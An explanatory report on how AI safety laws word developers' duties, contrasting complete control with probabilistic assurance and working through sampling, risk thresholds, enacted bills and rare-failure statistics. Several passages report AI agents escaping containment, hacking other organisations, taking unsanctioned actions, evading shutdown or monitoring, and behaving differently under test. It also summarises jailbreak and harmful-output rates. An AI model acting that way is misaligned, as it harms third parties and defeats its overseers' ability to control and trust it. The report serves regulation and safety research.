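# Complete control or probabilistic assurance: two regulatory standards for AI developers

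## Two ways to write a safety duty for AI developers

Laws and bills on AI use two kinds of wording for a developer's safety duty. Under a complete-control standard, the developer must keep its models under control without exception, and any failure, however rare or minor, breaches the duty. Under probabilistic assurance, the developer must produce evidence, to a stated level of confidence, that the probability of a stated harm is below a stated limit. Older industries mostly mix the two. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which are pass-or-fail rules that must hold in a named scenario regardless of how likely it is.

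The wording matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their outputs are partly random, people use them in ways nobody planned, and developers learn what the models can do largely by trying them out. What "control" could mean for such a product depends on how it works.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Separate software, called the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

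Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example in *The Token Not Taken*. A customer-service model receives the words "refund order please" and assigns probabilities to four possible next tokens: 63.7% to looking up the order, 20.2% to escalating the case, 14.2% to asking for clarification and 1.9% to denying the request. A decoder that always takes the most probable token will look up the order every time, but one that samples at random in proportion to the probabilities will deny the request about once in fifty tries. Developers can shift these odds with a setting called temperature. The chance of a denial falls to about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 7.9% at 2.0, although the model's scores stay the same.

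A different token may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change the action taken by an agent (a model that acts through software tools). The result of that action then becomes part of what the model reads next. Hydari and Iqbal trace how one differing token can lead two runs of the same agent to materially different outcomes.

Most people use an AI system rather than a model on its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, rules about who gets access, and monitoring after launch. A filter can stop a dangerous answer without making the model less able to write it, so a duty about the model differs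 from a duty about the system. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards inherent and the risk that remains afterwards residual, a distinction that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard in mature safety-critical industries. The difference between the two matters most when a developer releases the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it without a filter.

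### Randomness and ignorance

Randomness and ignorance both make a model's behaviour hard to foresee, but they call for different remedies. Statisticians call uncertainty from randomness aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. More information reduces only the epistemic kind. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no extra information will improve on a forecast of 50% heads. But *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could beat 50%, so what counts as random depends on how the analyst models the process.

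The developer of a language model controls the source of randomness in its output. The decoder selects tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly when given the same starting number. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with identical weights, inputs, starting numbers and computing conditions will generate the same text, token for token.

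Ordinary servers do not meet those conditions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the decoder always taking the top token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers varied because a server handles many users' requests in batches whose size depends on its workload, and batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a new order can change the sum slightly and flip a near-tie between two tokens. After the company's engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable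 version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

So a developer could remove most of the randomness, though the model would run more slowly. This would probably add little safety, because a repeatable model gives the same answer to the same input even when that answer is dangerous, and a user who changes one word has made a new input. The developer would still not know which inputs lead to dangerous answers. That uncertainty comes from ignorance, and Touzet and colleagues put most of the uncertainty about advanced AI in this category. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the weights, and training fits billions or trillions of numbers to data, whereas an aircraft maker assembles parts that somebody designed. They expect the ignorance to last as long as developers build models this way. Repeating a test a thousand times measures the randomness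 well, but it gives no information about inputs that nobody thought to test.

### What engineers mean by control

Engineers use "control" in a weaker sense than the ordinary idea of complete control, which suggests foreseeing and preventing every mishap. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) gives the example of a heating and cooling system that keeps an office within 2°C of 20°C. The system senses the temperature, decides whether to heat or cool, acts, and senses again, without forecasting the weather. It can still fail if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or the thermostat takes only one reading a year. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the meaning of "reliably" depends on the context. One of its examples is equipment with a target of 95% uptime, which can be under control in this sense while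 standing idle one hour in twenty.

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, want to apply this idea to generative models. They argue that control engineers never needed a full analytical description of a jet engine or a chemical reactor. Instead, the engineers measured a few important quantities and corrected them through feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that the same method should work on a model while it generates text. They think something like it is necessary because no training procedure can cover in advance every user, task and setting the model will encounter.

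The analogy is weak on measurement. Temperature is one number on an agreed scale, but nobody has an equally good way to measure whether an answer helps someone poison a reservoir, and a filter that tries will block some harmless answers and allow some harmful ones. Still, the engineering usage shows that a law telling a developer to "maintain control" is ambiguous unless it specifies the limits, which the complete-control standard sets at zero.

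### Four things a developer might have to control

A duty of control could cover the model's outputs, its users and their purposes, the means of stopping the model, or the developer's knowledge of what it can do. Requiring completeness makes sense for some of these but little sense for others.

People usually think of a safety duty as covering a model's outputs. A duty without exceptions is hard to meet here because the model picks its outputs partly at random and, more seriously, because the possible inputs are endless. Such a duty might still work for a narrow class of outputs that ordinary software can recognise exactly. For example, a program outside the model can block every payment above a fixed sum by comparing two numbers. But no program can recognise all help with a poisoning, because useful help may look like a chemistry lesson.

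Control over use includes control over who uses the model and over what they use it for. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can almost always turn away anyone without an account, but it cannot see why an account holder is asking about water treatment. A developer that releases the weights gives up both kinds of control.

A safety duty can also cover whether anyone can stop, contain or recall the model. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes human controllability as the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override an AI system. An inspector can test this by ordering a shutdown and watching what happens, so a pass-or-fail duty makes sense here, at least for a model on the developer's own servers. Amo Alonso and Pavone mention that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made a leading AI company switch off two of its top models because of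 signs of a possible jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Nobody can carry out such an order for weights that thousands of strangers have already copied, and even a model that a company hosts and can switch off may have a stolen copy somewhere.

Knowing a model's abilities is the oddest candidate for an absolute duty. No developer can sensibly promise to know everything its model can do, and no regulator could check the promise, since a list of abilities leaves out those nobody thought to look for. Evaluators depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and more effort can reveal more abilities. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release. A duty to run named tests and publish the results is different because compliance is a yes-or-no matter.

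A politician who demands complete control and a developer who calls it impossible may therefore both be right, if the politician means being able to switch the system off and the developer means controlling its outputs.

### Risk, and the margin around it

Probabilistic assurance needs a definition of risk, which usually combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Touzet and colleagues take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many international product-safety standards, and from a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, which describes a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. On this definition, a trivial error every day can be a smaller risk than a mass poisoning once in a century. A risk threshold is the level of likelihood and severity above which the rule forbids the activity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues,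 2024) gives a sample threshold, under which a system fails if it has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

AI companies seldom write their limits this way. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ability is easier to measure than risk, but it is an imperfect proxy because measuring it reveals little about who might want to use the model for harm or what other obstacles they would face.

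Because estimates can be wrong, engineers also keep a safety margin, the distance between expected operation and the point of failure. A bridge meant for 20-tonne lorries may be strong enough for 60-tonne ones. Buhl and colleagues include something similar in their sketch for an AI system. The assessment allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and surrounding software, and for some further training. The developer must prepare a new assessment once the model exceeds that allowance. A margin makes failure less likely but not impossible, so it can decide whether a system meets a risk threshold, while under a complete-control standard it may prevent a failure but gives the developer no defence if one occurs.

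### Five parts of a standard

Any safety standard must specify which harm it covers, where the threshold lies, what evidence counts, who carries the burden of proof and what follows a breach. Whoever carries the burden of proof, the developer or the regulator, loses when the evidence is insufficient. The example below sets out these five parts for each kind of duty, using invented numbers and a model that must not help anyone poison a public water supply.

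| Part | Complete-control duty | Probabilistic duty |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Any answer that gives real help with the crime | A poisoning that kills ten or more people and that would not have happened without the system's help |
| Threshold | No such answer, ever | A chance below one in 100,000 per year |
| Evidence accepted | Before release, a proof that covers every possible input; after release, a clean record so far | Tests, attacks by hired experts, usage records and estimates of what criminals could do with an answer, at 95% confidence |
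| Burden of proof | On the developer before release, or on the regulator afterwards | On the developer, who may not release the system until the evidence supports the number |
| Response to a breach | A penalty or withdrawal after one answer, even if nobody comes to harm | Restrictions until a new estimate falls below the threshold; a single bad answer leads to a review |

In the table, the complete-control duty is measured in answers and the probabilistic duty in poisonings. A lawmaker could mix them, for instance by capping the rate of bad answers, but risk includes severity, so a probabilistic duty tends to be about actual harm. That makes the evidence harder to assemble, because someone has to estimate how many people would try, how many would have managed without help, and how often the police would catch them first. Touzet and colleagues complain that most public risk estimates for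 AI measure only what models can do, which is just one input to such a calculation.

Compliance with the complete-control duty is harder to demonstrate. A failed test can refute the claim that a model never helps, but no number of passed tests can establish it. That would require a proof. Touzet and colleagues think the opacity of current models hinders such strong guarantees, so they call for research into designs that allow them.

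The effect of either duty also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe the usual presumption behind a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), which is that the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. With a threshold of zero, that presumption would keep every open-ended language model off the market. If the burden were on the regulator instead, the same threshold would let every model go on sale until somebody caught it failing, so a duty of control can work as either a ban or a later fine. The burden also matters under a probabilistic duty. A developer benefits from not investigating the risk closely if the regulator must show that it is too high, but the same ignorance keeps the product off the market if the developer must show that it is low.

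The probabilistic duty looks worst in its response to a breach. Ten people could die in a poisoning that the system made possible, and the developer might have broken no rule, because an event with a one in 100,000 chance can still happen. That would be very hard to explain to the families, and it is probably the best argument for the complete-control wording. However, a regulator need not accept the developer's estimate after such an event. If a poisoning happened in the first year, it would be far more likely that the estimate was wrong than that the developer was unlucky, so the regulator would have good reason to suspend the system and make the developer redo the estimate.

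## How current laws and bills word the duty

As of December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted safety laws for frontier models, and none requires complete control. The laws require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans or report incidents. Under the EU's guidance, developers should also proceed only if they can justify the risk as acceptable. Demands for complete control appear in speeches, press releases and the titles of bills, but the bills themselves mostly ban certain abilities or slow down certain work, so a developer could violate them even if its model had never disobeyed anyone.

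The texts below are ordered from strictest to loosest. The order is approximate because a text can set an absolute requirement on one point, such as the power to shut a model down, and be lenient on everything else.

### A ban on abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) is the strictest of these texts, and its sponsors, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, describe it in terms of complete control. In their announcement of 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), Sanders says he wants to ban "the creation of systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar asks Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control".

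Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence by ability. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts as superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying such a system. The ban would cover an AI that outperformed people at most tasks even if it obeyed every instruction, but not a weak AI that ignored one instruction in ten.

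The bill also bans some systems that fall short of superintelligence. A critical article in the magazine Reason quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of them, even inside the company that made it. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. These capability thresholds are unusual because no safeguard would make the system legal and "could lead to" sets no minimum likelihood.

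The bill comes closest to a duty of control in its treatment of shutdown. The sponsors' announcement lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would ban. According to their summary, a proposed federal agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which suggests that a developer might get a chance to fix the model first. Either way, the rule applies to what a model can do. If an evaluator got a model to dodge a shutdown command in a test, the rule would presumably cover it, even if the model had never done so in use.

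The burden of proof is split between developers and the government. Advanced AI development would stop until the new agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models, so any uncertainty in the meantime would work against developers. But the government would have to prosecute someone to punish them. The summary proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

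*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported the bill's unveiling on 23 September. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Casar said in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" in the new Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI).

### Calls for control that bind nobody

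The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build it. The statement doesn't define "controllably", and scientists can agree that something is safe without believing that it never causes harm, as they broadly do with vaccines. A very good probabilistic case might therefore meet the consensus condition if it convinced enough scientists.

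On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The word "always" implies a complete-control standard. The headline from Burnham's office, "humans must remain in control of AI", could describe several duties, including a duty to keep a working off switch and a duty to prevent every harmful output. The call is a proposal for an international agreement, so it does not yet bind developers.

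### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

California's SB 27 has the most explicit title of these bills. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with support from state Attorney General Rob Bonta. Becker said AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it", as White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

The main provisions of SB 27 would limit the pace of frontier AI research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two rules that would start on 1 April 2027. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. Both rules would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. One rule would cap the share of its computing power that a developer may use for this research, including training,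 experiments and running AI agents. The other would bar a developer from using a model to automate frontier AI research until a waiting period has passed since the model's weights last changed. During that period, the developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work.

The bill leaves both figures blank. If the legislature set the cap at 50%, a developer that used 51% would breach it and one that used 49% would comply with it, regardless of whether their models behaved perfectly or escaped. Becker argues that slower progress would let safety work catch up, so the bill's purpose is human control. The duty itself concerns computing power and time, which are much easier to measure than control, although Lifland and colleagues note that the bill lets developers choose how they count.

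For these two rules, the state would need to show only that a developer had breached a limit. The fine for each violation and each day could reach $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater; the bill also leaves that percentage blank. The state's emergency services office could impose other limits from July 2027, and Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. But the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, so the burden for these other limits would fall on the regulator.

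Other California lawmakers want to go further. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. One state lawmaker said California must ensure "that humans remain in control of AI—not the other way around" (Common Dreams, *California Moves to Rein In Runaway AI Development 'While There's Still Time'*, 2026). The legislature starts work on all these bills in January 2027.

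### SB 1047, from assurance to care

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer than SB 27 to regulating control directly, though its wording softened as it moved through the legislature in 2024. The version Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, allowing for a safety margin and later modification. A later draft changed the standard to "reasonable assurance", a phrase that nuclear law also uses, and amendments in August changed it to "reasonable care".

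The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care replaced a standard about evidence with one about conduct. Suppose a developer ran every test that experts recommended, found nothing and released the model, although the tests were known to be poor at finding dangerous abilities. The developer has probably taken reasonable care, but it may still lack reasonable assurance because nobody has good evidence that the model is safe. Because the science of testing is immature, a release could easily meet one standard and fail the other.

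The burden of proof also shifted. Under an earlier draft, a senior company officer had to certify compliance to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, and the California Legislature noted in its digest that the bill would expand the crime of perjury. Committee amendments then removed the exemption for models shown to be safe and added outside audits from 2028, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the Legislature's late text, the developer would have sent a statement of compliance to the attorney general, who would have had to prove carelessness in court to punish it.

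One duty stayed absolute, without the qualifier "reasonable". Before training a large model, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This requirement covered only the training run and the copies that the developer itself controlled.

The final text also barred release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It set numerical thresholds for some of the harm but not for the likelihood. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message, as quoted in a later California Assembly analysis, that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

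### Acceptable risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a risk threshold than any other law in force. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. The Act's introductory recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, list "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks a developer should consider.

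The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies details that the Act leaves open. It is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the Act. One of the four risks that every signatory must examine under the Code is loss of control, described as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" allows for some failures, as in Chin and colleagues' definition of control.

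Under the Code, a developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer sets its own criteria, which must include measurable risk tiers based on the model's abilities and may also use estimates of risk. It must explain why the criteria are suitable and leave a safety margin. This resembles probabilistic assurance in form, since the developer must present evidence before proceeding. However, the Code sets no maximum probability or required confidence level, so two developers could comply with quite different limits. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

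### Reasonable steps in the federal drafts

In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were discussing a bill based on a "duty of care". Under the bill, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws.

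The developer would have to produce evidence of its own conduct when asked. It could pass by showing that it had run sensible tests and acted on the results, without estimating how likely a catastrophe was. The duty may also cover only "known" risks, the word used in the headline of Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. If the final text included that word, a developer would have no duty under it to reduce a risk it had not discovered.

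In October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which sets its trigger at 50 deaths or $1 billion. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophic risk was imminent. That burden on the regulator is about as heavy as in any text here, since it would have to prove both how severe the harm would be and how soon it would come. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on overriding state laws.

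### Published plans and incident reports

California's current law on frontier models, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), came out of the failure of SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill, and it has applied since January 2026. A California Assembly analysis says the law takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) summarises the law's main duties. Large developers must publish and implement a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports. Each developer chooses the capability thresholds in its framework and decides what to do when a model reaches one, but it must then follow the published framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promised in its framework never to lose control of a model would therefore create a complete-control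 duty for itself, which gives companies a reason to avoid such promises.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one route to such harm. Evasion alone doesn't meet the definition, because the casualties or damage must also be foreseeable. Similarly, the reporting rules cover loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

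This became a practical problem after AI agents escaped over the summer. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government, including the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That attack would clearly breach a complete-control standard.

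New York and Illinois have passed laws of the same general type as California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025 that would have barred the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

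Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53, on the same day as SB 27. Developers would have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest companies, and the emergency services office could issue orders to contain an incident. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The reporting rules would cover escapes like those of the summer. Mowshowitz adds that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

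The "ASSURE" in the bill's short title, the ASSURE Act, stands for "AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement". The name only partly describes the bill. Assessments and resident evaluators would produce much of the evidence that probabilistic assurance needs, but Bauer-Kahan's summary gives no maximum level of risk. Without one, even a thorough assessment can leave open whether the model is safe enough.

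### The texts side by side

| Text | Object of the duty | Threshold | Burden of proof | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | A system's abilities | Superintelligence, or one of six precursor traits | On developers during the pause; on prosecutors for penalties | Introduced in September 2026; not law |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | On those who want to build it | Public statement from 2025; no legal force |
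| UK prime minister's call | Human control of AI, undefined | No exceptions | Unspecified | Proposal for an international agreement |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) | Computing power for AI research; delay before internal use | A percentage and a period, both blank | On the state, which must show that a developer crossed a line or justify further limits | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
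| SB 1047 | Ability to shut down; release of dangerous models | Full shutdown; no "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | On the developer in early drafts; on the attorney general in the final text | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk | "Acceptable", by criteria that the developer sets and justifies | On the developer | Act in force; Code voluntary |
| ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Catastrophic risk before internal use and release | No stated level of risk | On the developer to assess; state-assigned evaluators check | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
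| Senate duty-of-care draft | The developer's conduct | Reasonable steps | On the developer, when the commerce secretary asks | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Catastrophic risk | 50 deaths or $1 billion; imminent risk before a block | On the government, in court | Published by Politico in October 2026 |
| SB 53 | The developer's own safety framework; incident reports | Set by the developer | On the attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
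| New York and Illinois laws | Safety frameworks; incident reports | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Enacted; New York's starts in January 2027 |

None of the laws or bills in the table states a maximum probability of harm, so none requires probabilistic assurance in the full sense either. The EU's Code comes closest on evidence, and SB 53 describes the harm in numbers, but both let the developer decide how much risk is too much.

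### Absolute duties in the laws now in force

Some duties in these laws apply without exception. A developer covered by SB 53 must publish a framework, and failing to do so is a breach even if no one is harmed. The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It also requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, and gives a "stop" button as an example. The rules for high-risk systems start to apply later than those for general-purpose models. Each of these duties covers a document, a purpose or a mechanism rather than the model's behaviour as a whole.

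Ordinary law can also apply to a loss of control, again based on the developer's conduct. White reports that Bonta has sued OpenAI, alleging that it did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing and that this led to the attack on Hugging Face. The word "adequately" allows OpenAI to argue that its precautions were good enough and that the escape happened anyway.

The lawmakers who speak most strongly about control may have left a duty never to lose it out of their bills because courts would have to decide what counts as losing control. Sanders and Casar can get a stricter result by banning the systems they fear, and Becker can get a more measurable one by capping computing power. Neither approach requires a definition of control, but either could stop work on a model that its developer has under control.

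## Random outputs and the arithmetic of rare failures

A common objection to a complete-control standard is that a language model picks its words partly at random, so nobody can guarantee what it will write. Arithmetic gives the objection some support, because a failure that is very unlikely in one use can be almost certain to happen at least once over millions of uses.

### The chance of at least one failure

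Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and no use affects any other. It gets through one use safely with probability 1 − p, and through N uses with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a failure probability of one in a million per use, the formula gives these results:

| Uses | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
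|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A million uses produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one failure is only 63%, because some sets of a million uses contain two or three failures and about 37% contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the average and the probability as roughly equal in a footnote, which works only when the average is well below one.

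If a model is used a billion times a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times a day. To keep the chance of any failure in a year below 1%, the developer would need a failure probability of about one in 36 trillion per use. A complete-control standard is therefore much harder to meet for popular products. At a failure rate of one in a million, a developer would almost certainly comply if its model were used 1,000 times, but would almost certainly be in breach if the same model were used ten million times.

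### When failures share a cause

Some queries are riskier than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability of producing a bad output, then multiply the chances that each one doesn't to get the chance that none do. They find that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the bad output.

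Dependence between failures changes the result more. Every user of a hosted model gets the same weights, so one widely shared jailbreak can cause many failures at once. Suppose a million uses fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and each group has a one-in-a-million chance that all its uses fail together and otherwise has no failures. The average is still one failure per million uses, but the chance of seeing any failure is 0.1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent, and any group that fails produces 1,000 failures. A million uses without a failure are also weaker evidence of safety, because they amount to only 1,000 independent trials.

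The same problem affects safeguards. If a model fails once in a million uses and a filter misses one bad answer in 1,000, the two together should fail once in a billion uses. That holds only if the filter's misses are independent of the model's failures, and an oddly worded request that makes the model fail may well make the filter miss the bad answer too.

Some recent incidents clustered in this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. The company had earlier searched only the roughly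 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three of the four cases, a rate of one in 47,000.

The UK AI Security Institute saw a far higher rate in a separate test of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The models and tasks differed, so these figures don't measure the same thing. A failure rate means little without a description of the situations it covers.

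### The rule of three

A developer that has run n independent trials without a failure can put an upper limit on p. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If p were any larger, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

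So 300 clean trials show that p is below about 1%, and a drug trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a billion, the figure aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures per flight hour, takes about three billion clean trials. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 billion.

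Someone also has to check the outputs. A checker that catches only half of the failures doubles the number of clean trials needed, to six billion. No team of people could read that many answers, so the checker would have to be another model. Angell and colleagues warn that model judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system might get harmful behaviour past them.

A service with a billion uses a day would reach three billion in three days. But those are real uses, so the developer would get the evidence only after exposing the public to the risk. It would also have to restart at least part of the count whenever it changed the model.

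### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

Researchers have looked for ways to avoid such large samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that when an output's true probability is far below 1/n, drawing n plain samples almost always gives an estimate of zero. The result therefore cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller.

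One alternative is importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures artificially common and then corrects the estimate to compensate. Suppose one input in a million triggers a failure. The tester draws from a different pool in which such inputs are 10,000 times as common, and finds ten failures in 1,000 trials. Each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 10/10,000 divided by 1,000, or one in a million.

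Wu and Hilton tried this on three very small language models. For each kind of input, they chose output tokens whose true probability lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had established by running each model about four billion times. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, ahead of plain sampling and a method that extrapolated from the numbers inside the model. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, although the probability of that hash is easy to work out. Importance sampling could fail in the same way on a model with a well-hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

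Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When the decoder always took the top token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. To avoid drawing so many samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change. With 500 samples, they could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

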